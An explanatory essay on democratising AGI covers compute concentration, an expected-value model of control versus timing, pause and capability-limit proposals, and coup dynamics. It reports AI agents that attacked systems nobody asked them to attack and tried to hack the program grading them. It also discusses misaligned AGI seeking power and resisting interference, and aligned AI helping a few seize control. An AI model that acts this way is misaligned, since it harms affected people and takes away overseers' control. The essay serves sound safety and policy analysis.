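# Should AGI development be democratised to keep power over advanced AI out of a few hands?

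## What democratising AGI means and who controls advanced AI now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it. Democratising AGI means sharing one or more of four things widely: its use, the ability to build it, its profits, and the decisions about it. People who favour this mostly fear that a few executives or officials will otherwise command a vast AI workforce that nobody else controls. Some of their critics would rather trust a single well-guarded project, because anyone could abuse a technology that everyone has. Others want nobody to build AGI, at least for now.

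"Democratise" covers measures that have little in common, and some of them conflict. This makes a particular proposal hard to judge even before one considers these arguments.

### The basic terms

AI systems such as ChatGPT rest on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly computing a likely next word and adding it. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well on its training material. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model, study it and retrain it to behave differently. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, customers send requests to the company's computers, and the company can change or end the service when it likes.

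Training and running a model both take computing power, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. A model's weights are of little use without computing power, and someone who can run ten million copies can do far more with the same weights than someone who can run ten.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, does not exist yet. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that even the companies' internal models had yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

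Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what those responsible for it intend. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, from misuse, where a person uses a working system to cause harm. The definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions count, so an AGI that faithfully obeys one person can be fully aligned and still concentrate power in the way supporters of democratisation worry about.

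### Four meanings of democratisation

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, looked at how AI companies use the word and found four meanings.

Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to use. Stability AI promised that Stable Diffusion, its image generator that ran on consumer graphics chips, would let billions of people make art within seconds.

Democratising development means helping more people design and build AI. For example, more than a thousand volunteers around the world spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government funded the project.

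Democratising profits means sharing them. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a substantial fraction of world output, for instance 1 per cent. *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts world output at about $110 trillion, so at 1 per cent the clause would apply only to a company with profits above $1.1 trillion. By comparison, Walmart, the company with the largest revenue in that study, takes in $680 billion a year before costs.

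Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, such as who may build it, who may use it, and what happens to the profits. One method is representative deliberation. Organisers choose citizens by lot to mirror the population, give them access to experts, and ask them for a recommendation. Meta ran national and transnational pilots of this kind, and then a nearly global one.

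A measure can advance one of these without affecting the others. Suppose a billion people use a model that one company controls. Use is then very widely shared, but the company alone still trains the next version, keeps the revenue and decides what the model will refuse to do, and the users have no vote. The Windfall Clause would distribute money without changing who makes the decisions.

Publishing a model's weights goes further than selling access, since outsiders can then alter the model. But somebody has to decide to publish. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended the release of Stable Diffusion by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Seger and colleagues point out that Mostaque was not addressing who should decide whether to release a model, or how. Stability AI made that decision alone. Weights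 can also become public without the developer's consent. Meta restricted its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked a week later.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance should be widely and fairly shared. This covers three of the four meanings of democratisation but leaves out development. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) quotes an older OpenAI statement that is blunter about development, holding that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists but that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

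The meanings can also conflict. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using a drug-discovery program, yet the same program can help design toxins for chemical weapons. A public that understood this might well vote to restrict the program. Democratic governance would then reduce democratic use and development. The benefits could still be shared, because a licensed laboratory could run the program and everyone could have the medicines.

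For this reason Seger and colleagues rank governance above use, development and profits. They argue that spreading those three is good only when it serves the interests and values of the people affected, and that democratic decision-making lets those people say whether it does. They would prefer speakers who mean "available to everyone" to say "broad accessibility". Their argument is about legitimacy, the acceptance that a decision came out of a fair and well-considered process, which doesn't guarantee that the decision will be wise. They also acknowledge that people who join open consultations select themselves, and that AI affects people outside any one parliament's jurisdiction. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) take the same position and add alignment to the requirement, but Aviv Ovadya co-wrote both papers, so the second develops the view more than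 it independently supports it.

Most AI researchers seem to mean something more limited by democratisation. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined research papers that explicitly invoke democratisation and found that 59 per cent did not state how it would come about and 75 per cent did not state its purpose. The stated purposes were mainly wider access and use, particularly by people without expertise. A proposal to "democratise AI" without further detail is therefore probably a proposal to widen access.

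### Three arrangements that share the word

Speakers who do have power in mind, and more than access, can still be talking about quite different arrangements.

In one version of democratised AGI, many people each have their own AI. Mostaque argued that nobody besides the Vietnamese knows what is best for people in Vietnam, so everyone should build the technology for themselves. This version involves no voting and resembles widespread property ownership more than an election. It protects against tyranny through the number of people able to resist, but that same wide distribution means nobody can recall a dangerous capability once it is out. And unless computing power spreads along with the model weights, people will own the same models without being equally able to run them.

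Another possibility is that an elected government owns the AI. Citizens have no system of their own and influence the government's system by voting. Between elections, the officials in charge control it, so democratic control depends on whether courts, legislators and voters can still restrain a government that has such a tool. Public ownership also goes much further than regulation, since a legislature can regulate AI companies without owning anything.

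The last is a single AI that follows majority votes. Anthropic took a small step in this direction with Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped draft principles for a language model. Doing the same with AGI would require reliable alignment, since a system that only appears to follow the vote is worse than having no such system. It would also require someone to frame the questions and guard the weights, and that person could overrule the public. Minorities would need protection too, because a majority can direct a very capable machine against them as easily as a dictator can.

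Someone who supports any one of these may firmly oppose the other two. For example, someone who wants every household to have its own AGI has little reason to welcome a state monopoly, even under a fairly elected government.

### Power, and its extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's capacity to get the results it wants, even when others resist. The clause about resistance matters because we can't yet tell how much power a company has if its customers like what it does.

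Extreme power concentration, closely following 80,000 Hours' wording, means a very small group making all the important decisions about the future, with no effective check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the most extreme case, in which a single country, company, or even person holds almost all global power. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their definition is somewhat broader, because it would include a regime that permanently subjugated 60 per cent of humanity and left the rest alone, even though that regime would not make all the important decisions.

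Either way, today's world is unequal but does not qualify. According to 80,000 Hours, the three richest men together own around $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people live on under $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, so the powerful still have rivals. Even a successful coup in the strongest state, though it could be a large step on the way, would not be enough by itself, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

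Market dominance does not meet all three conditions either. Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs. But Google and Amazon design their own chips, governments can regulate or break up a monopolist, and most people's political rights do not depend on who sells processors. Nvidia may meet the first condition, but it is far from meeting the other two.

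Dominant companies and dictators have so far stayed open to challenge largely because they need other people. A head of state relies on generals and senior officials, a chief executive relies on a board and staff, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. If AI could do those jobs, a leader would no longer have to persuade anyone to do them, which is why writers on the subject treat AI differently from earlier machinery.

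*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as an outcome in which humanity as a whole loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic means of regaining it. Extreme concentration of power differs because a few humans remain in charge, but the same test of permanence applies. Handing decisions to an AI system or its owner is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For a legislator, the practical question about any new concentration of power is who could undo it and how.

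### Who controls advanced AI in December 2026

A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, according to *Epoch AI's Leading AI companies*, an overview from a research group that tracks the industry. The five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were all part of American companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

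The labs' computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million, Anthropic at probably over a million and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind's total is harder to estimate because Google divides its chips among many uses, so Epoch AI gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest goes to uses such as recommending videos, generating images, biology and running open-weight models, which are not far behind the labs' own models in quality.

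That share may grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world total and quadrupled their computing power each year while the total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naïve illustration and doubts that chip production could sustain such growth without dramatic changes in the economy.

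Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count because Meta by itself has about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from such firms, so the companies with the best-known models depend on suppliers that in some cases also compete with them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners.

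The cost of a frontier model depends on what one counts. People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the finished model. For xAI's Grok 4, that is an estimated $480 million. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run to date was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. The final run may therefore account for only about 10 per cent of what a newcomer would need to spend on computing.

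Spending has risen steeply since. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about ninety times as much at an annual rate, though the spending covers serving customers as well as building models. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it starts operating, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

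The public cannot use the best models this money pays for. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check most of it. Some of it is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years.

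According to the same account, people inside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist.

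This is awkward for supporters of democratisation. The employees who want to withhold these models are worried about safety, and they may be right, but withholding the models would give a small staff sole use of the most capable AI in the world. Government controls on release do not apply to a model that its developer never releases. 80,000 Hours had warned that tighter access could prevent catastrophic misuse but, if done badly, could leave only a few executives or officials with the most powerful capabilities. Some insiders want the companies to keep the models and release products built on them for business, science and mathematics. This is the same as the drug-discovery solution, except that no outside body has licensed the laboratory.

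### Whether large models are too big to democratise

Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, thinks democratising large models is illusory. Making one requires collecting data across the world, checking and classifying it, designing and training the model, and refining it with human labour, much of it outsourced to poorer countries. Data and systems age, so the developer has to keep repeating this work, which only organisations with a great deal of capital can do. Rehak compares such AI to nuclear power, which powerful entities run centrally, leasing out access while keeping control. In Rehak's view, publishing a mid-sized model for people to run at home changes little, because they still lack the other ingredients for making one. Small, highly specialised systems with modest data might be an exception.

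Rehak also doubts that AGI is possible on present computers, but the objection does not depend on this. If anything, it gets stronger as models improve, because spending has risen so much. Volunteers built a large model, BLOOM, with government funding in 2022, when frontier models cost a small fraction of what they do now.

Some evidence, however, suggests that companies behind the frontier can catch up for much less money than the leaders spend. They can learn from published work, rumour and the leaders' own models which ideas are worth trying, and so skip many of the failures. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over roughly a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. A medium-sized country or a consortium of universities could afford what either Chinese company spent. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because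 there are only three companies to compare and one doesn't fit the pattern. Companies that catch up this way also need a leader to follow, and the leader still decides what is developed first.

The objection is therefore strong against democratising the development of frontier models, and it shows how little control customers gain from access. It is much weaker against sharing profits or decisions. Rehak's own comparison suggests this, since households don't run reactors, but legislatures license and tax them and in some countries have shut them down. Rehak ends by calling for society to govern AI, which is the fourth kind of democratisation that Seger and colleagues describe.

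## Deciding whether control matters more than timing

A legislator with limited time and influence can try to slow AGI down or spread control over it. Supporters of broad distribution usually put control first. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies hold power because they control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people. He did not list a future in which nobody builds superintelligence. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls the future "where power is broadly distributed" the safer one.

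The argument for putting control first has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI will come.
2. Its makers can direct it.
3. It gives whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
4. The outcome therefore depends on who the controllers are, and this matters more than when AGI arrives.

Each premise has serious critics, and the conclusion claims rather more than the premises support.

### Testing the premises

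Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that AGI will come, and in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he calls the passage humanity is entering "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find worth building. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also treat superintelligence as optional, writing that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future.

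A weaker premise, that AGI will probably come unless several powerful governments act together to prevent it, is easier to defend. A funder or a small country can reasonably plan on the assumption that AGI will come, but the American and Chinese governments can't, because they are among the few actors who could prevent it.

There is more doubt about whether the makers can direct AGI. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI assumes that AI will remain a "mere tool" indefinitely. He expects many current trends in AI behaviour to reverse, perhaps suddenly, once systems are capable enough. Anthony Aguirre goes further in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his case against building AGI now. He argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and have no method, even in theory, for making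 a system reliably care about what people care about.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines the usual argument for expecting a misaligned AGI to be dangerous. In this argument, power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with goals its makers did not intend would have a reason to gather power and to stop people interfering.

One objection is that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks, so a system might do better by working directly on its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to humans, and that some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", can always use more resources, unlike "have fun tonight". Another objection is that an AGI might have no overall goal, only a bundle of habits that different situations trigger. They answer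 that any system worth calling AGI could probably plan, and that the habits training selects for usefulness could include grabbing power. They consider the argument that AGI would seek power credible but not established, and think that settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but he worries that a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could do catastrophic damage.

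None of this makes it impossible to direct advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed and depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models. So the second premise is best treated as a probability that people can change. It is probably lower for superintelligence than for AGI. Altman and Brockman warn in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

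*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very severe outcome. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly of aligned AGI could take control of humanity. But if ten companies in several countries had comparable systems, and customers could pick one that served them, no single controller would be in that position. Aguirre points out that whoever got AGI first would also have to stop everyone else from getting it. Rivals, some with nuclear weapons, would anticipate this and have strong reason to steal or destroy the system. A short lead would probably not be decisive, though an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could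 turn it into a long one.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that control matters more than timing, because the date affects who is in control. A different company or government may be ahead in 2035 than in 2028, under different laws and with better or worse alignment methods. Timing matters in large part because it affects control, but it also matters directly, since people die while they wait for treatments. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease a few years before there was a cure.

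### A model of the choice

A simple model helps to show what the disagreement turns on. Let p be the chance that AI stays under human control, and let q be the chance that this control is broad if it exists at all. B, C and L are the values of broad control, narrow control and loss of control. The expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances, is then

p[qB + (1 − q)C] + (1 − p)L.

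Suppose p = 0.7, q = 0.5, B = 100 and L = 0, which are illustrative values, not estimates. The remaining unknown is C, the value of a world that a few people control. An optimist who expects the rulers to share some of the wealth might set C at 20. A pessimist might set it at −50, which would make narrow control worse than losing control altogether.

| Change from the starting point | Effect if C = 20 | Effect if C = −50 |
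|---|---|---|
| q rises by 0.1 | +5.6 | +10.5 |
| p rises by 0.1 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| p rises by 0.1 and q falls by 0.1 | −0.4 | −9.5 |
| q rises by 0.1 and p falls by 0.1 | −1.2 | +6.5 |
| Both rise by 0.1 | +12.4 | +14.5 |

The priority of broadening control depends largely on how bad narrow control is. At C = 20, making AI easier to control and making control broader are worth almost the same. At C = −50, broadening control is worth about four times as much. With these numbers, the two are equally valuable when C is about 17, and below that, raising q is worth more than raising p by the same amount.

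This is because better alignment increases the chance of both kinds of human control. If half of the controlled futures are terrible, much of the benefit of control disappears. If C were below −100, as it might be if a ruler kept many people alive in misery, raising p would reduce the expected value until q also improved.

The value of B also matters. Broad control is dangerous too because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, any one of the many people with access to an AGI could try to use it to subjugate the rest. If this lowers B to 60 while C stays at 20, raising q by 0.1 adds only 2.8, whereas raising p by 0.1 adds 4. Someone who thinks wide access is dangerous and rule by a small group is tolerable should therefore work on alignment first.

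Raising p by 0.1 may also cost much more or much less than raising q by the same amount. A funder who knows how to raise p by 0.1 but doesn't know how to raise q should probably fund alignment even at C = −50. The model's most important weakness, however, is that it lets p and q move separately, when in practice a measure that improves one can damage the other.

### Why better alignment can help a would-be ruler

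A dictator can't carry out a plan with an AI system that doesn't follow instructions, and alignment removes this obstacle. The philosopher Friederich made this point in a 2023 paper, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on it.

Friederich separates the risk of misaligned AGI from the risk that people will abuse aligned AGI. The risk of misalignment is greatest during the transition, and falls to nearly nothing if researchers learn to align such systems and apply what they have learned. The risk of abuse lasts as long as the systems exist, because kind operators can change their minds or hand over to worse ones. Even a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophic abuse would add up to about a 63 per cent chance of at least one case in a century.

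The dilemma is that misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, while aligned AGI might let some humans disempower the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it can be escaped in principle, because some approaches to alignment need not make misuse easier. But they find that many current techniques and foreseeable improvements plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In the model, this corresponds to p rising by 0.1 and q falling by 0.1. At C = 20 these changes nearly cancel out, but at C = −50 they remove more than half of the original expected value of 17.5.

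They recommend methods that make systems robust against manipulation, AI control (safeguards meant to work even on a misaligned system) and, above all, good governance. Models already refuse some orders. Aguirre notes that the model behind ChatGPT won't design poisons even when an OpenAI employee asks. Such refusals could obstruct a coup, but a group that holds the weights can retrain the model until it obeys.

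Friederich considers more familiar remedies and finds none very promising. A country could allow only elected leaders to use the most powerful functions of AGI, under strict rules. But a system that follows the leader's intentions resembles an army that puts the leader above the law, and it would not resist if the leader ignored the rules. Several AGI operators might instead keep one another in check. Friederich doubts that this would be stable, because an attack with AGI could be covert and deniable, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on everyone being able to tell when someone has used a nuclear weapon.

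Friederich proposes that liberal democracies develop AGI as an "intergenerational social project", with norms of its own that survive changes of government and owner, rather than align it with any operator. Universities and constitutional courts are two models. Academic freedom, for example, helps universities resist being used for personal or ideological ends. Such an AGI would respect human rights, contribute to human welfare and refuse to let any individual take it over. The state or a heavily regulated company could own it.

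The weakness is that developers would have to give the system these norms reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. A system that resists capture will also resist correction if its makers got the norms wrong. In the model's terms, Friederich gives up some human control and hopes that developers can make the result good, which amounts to raising L instead of p or q. The people who wrote the norms would also have great influence over everyone who came later.

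Friederich admits that the strategy is grossly underspecified and that countries that reject human rights pose a problem for it. Accommodating them would weaken the AGI's constitutional role, but excluding them may lead them to build their own AGI. One answer is for democracies to build AGI first and make membership economically attractive. Friederich accepts that such a race would be very dangerous if misalignment proved to be the larger risk.

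### The case for a pause

Delay could raise both p and q. In the model, raising both by 0.1 is worth more than twice as much as raising p alone by the same amount, whichever value of C one prefers. This is the strongest reason to doubt that timing matters less than control.

Alignment researchers could make good use of extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them for these risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to understand. In his view, even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

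More time could also broaden control, because legislatures, courts and regulators work slowly. A parliament may need years to pass a law and set up a competent agency, and by then the companies it meant to regulate may have models several generations newer. Aguirre argues that people could perhaps adapt to job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, but only with much more time. Rules are also far easier to write before AGI exists, while leaders still need people who can refuse to cooperate.

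Fast progress also widens leads. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI research becomes ten times faster, those three months contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. Slower progress would keep the gap in capability small without anyone having to take technology away from the leader, and it would give followers more time to catch up.

Aguirre sees only four ways for the race to AGI to end: the competitors stop, one of them wins and stops the others, they destroy one another's ability to continue, or several race on to superintelligence. He settles on stopping, because trying to win invites attack, and racing on means either losing control to the machines or leaving hostile powers with extraordinary weapons. Some people who worry mainly about extreme power concentration also want a ban on superintelligence until someone knows how to build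 it safely. Such a ban might have to cover AGI too, since AGI could do the research that leads to superintelligence.

Delay also postpones the benefits of AGI. If a year's delay raised both p and q by 0.01, the gain in the model would be about 1.2 points when C = 20 and 1.3 when C = −50. Waiting would be worthwhile if having the benefits a year earlier was worth less than that, or roughly 1 per cent of the value of a good outcome. Someone who counts the welfare of many future generations will probably find that easy to accept, but a person with a fatal illness that AI might soon cure may not.

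### Who would enforce it

Someone has to enforce a pause, and whoever does gains power. The enforcer has to find large training runs, inspect data centres and punish those who cheat, including powerful companies and states. At present a frontier run takes so many chips that there are few places to look. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to look in more places and the surveillance would become more intrusive. Friederich adds that it would be hard to distinguish research that leads to AGI from other AI research, and that a ban in the democracies would not stop developers elsewhere.

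The worst arrangement would let the enforcer keep the most capable models for itself and justify its monopoly as a safety measure. Suppose a pause raised p from 0.7 to 0.8, but the enforcer's new power reduced q from 0.5. With C = −50, the pause would do harm if q fell below about 0.48. With C = 20, it would do harm only if q fell below about 0.41.

This doesn't defeat the case for a pause, since a body can inspect data centres without running its own AGI. But its design would matter a great deal. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. The United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors, and draw on arms control experience. A single government would find it harder to capture such a body, but powerful states might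 find it easier to ignore.

Companies could instead slow down by agreement. Amodei proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this access. But Amodei wants coordination that doesn't sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. A slowdown on those terms could raise p, but it would do little for q because the same companies would stay in front.

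Karpf objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which in Karpf's view is winning the race. Bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator without that backing, who has a desk at an AI company and earns a fraction of its employees' pay, will eventually apply for a job there. This implies that legislators should give evaluators legal powers and a source of income that the company does not control.

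### The proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed something between a pause and unrestricted development. AI companies would agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. In the same post they argued that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

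They suggest perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. After pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, developers test it on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each word fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments.

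On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure of intelligence and published the company's own scores. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in the score can accompany very large differences in what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

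The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But a company could agree to the whole proposal today without having to change anything.

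Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at one can't be compared with 0.8 at another.

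Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Kaplan argues that if an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

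In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a strict cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial delay, but capability would keep rising.

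Anthropic has chosen to limit speed more directly. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the company's own.

Altman and Brockman present a limit on capability as a way to keep humans in control, but it could also help spread power. If the leaders had to stop at a threshold, others could catch up, and no group could use a vastly superior system against everyone else. To work, the limit would have to cover the models that companies keep for internal use, which outsiders cannot test. Kaplan therefore wants to place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they would face the problems of pay and independence that Karpf describes.

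## Estimating the chance that a few people take control

How urgent it is to broaden control also depends on how likely a few people are to take it. The model above started q at 0.5 only as an illustration. A better estimate depends on why rulers have had to share power so far, whether AI would remove that need, and who would be in a position to try to take control.

### Why rulers have needed other people

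Rulers need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a member of the group EuroSafeAI points out that nobody designed this check on power. It exists because rulers depend on human labour, and it could disappear if they no longer do.

Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination game. Officers want to be on the winning side, so each acts on what they expect the others to do. A plot that many officers privately support can still fail if they expect the rest to stay loyal to the government. Democracies benefit from this because an elected government's legitimacy helps everyone guess which side the others will take. But a plotter with an army of machines that all obeyed him or her would not need to win anyone over.

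Officials usually resist more quietly. They can delay an order, ask for legal advice or talk to a journalist. An AI system that does what its operator intends would do none of this unless its developers had trained it to.

Workers can strike, but a strike does a ruler little harm once machines can do the work. Labour now receives about 55 per cent of GDP. As AI takes over more tasks, more of that income would go to the owners of capital, who are far fewer. The EuroSafeAI author argues that competition wouldn't prevent this. It might shift the gains from AI companies to chip makers or to businesses that use the models, but capital owners own all of these companies.

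A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Oil states can fund themselves without taxing many people, and on the whole they have a poor political record. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends this comparison to AI, arguing that governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people if most revenue came from AI. Norway has prospered from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong institutions before it found oil. Countries with good institutions may therefore keep them, at least for a while.

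The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, although the EuroSafeAI author now doubts this because of Turkey. Those richer democracies owed most of their wealth to people's work, so it isn't clear that the pattern would hold in a country that owed its wealth to machines.

These checks can weaken without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and a competitor that doesn't loses business. The companies that automate then have more money to spend on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for a government to protect jobs. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but this gives them less control once the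 economy and the state no longer depend on their participation.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that humanity as a whole will lose its influence, possibly including the executives and ministers who seemed to benefit at first. Their argument therefore gives a good reason to expect ordinary people to lose power, but a weaker one to expect a few particular people to gain it.

Which jobs remain also matters, because people could keep millions of jobs and still lose most of their power to refuse. The EuroSafeAI author expects some work to stay human for longer, either because the law protects it or because customers want a person, as they may in care work. A strike by carers would cause real hardship, but it would threaten a regime less than a mutiny or a strike at the power stations.

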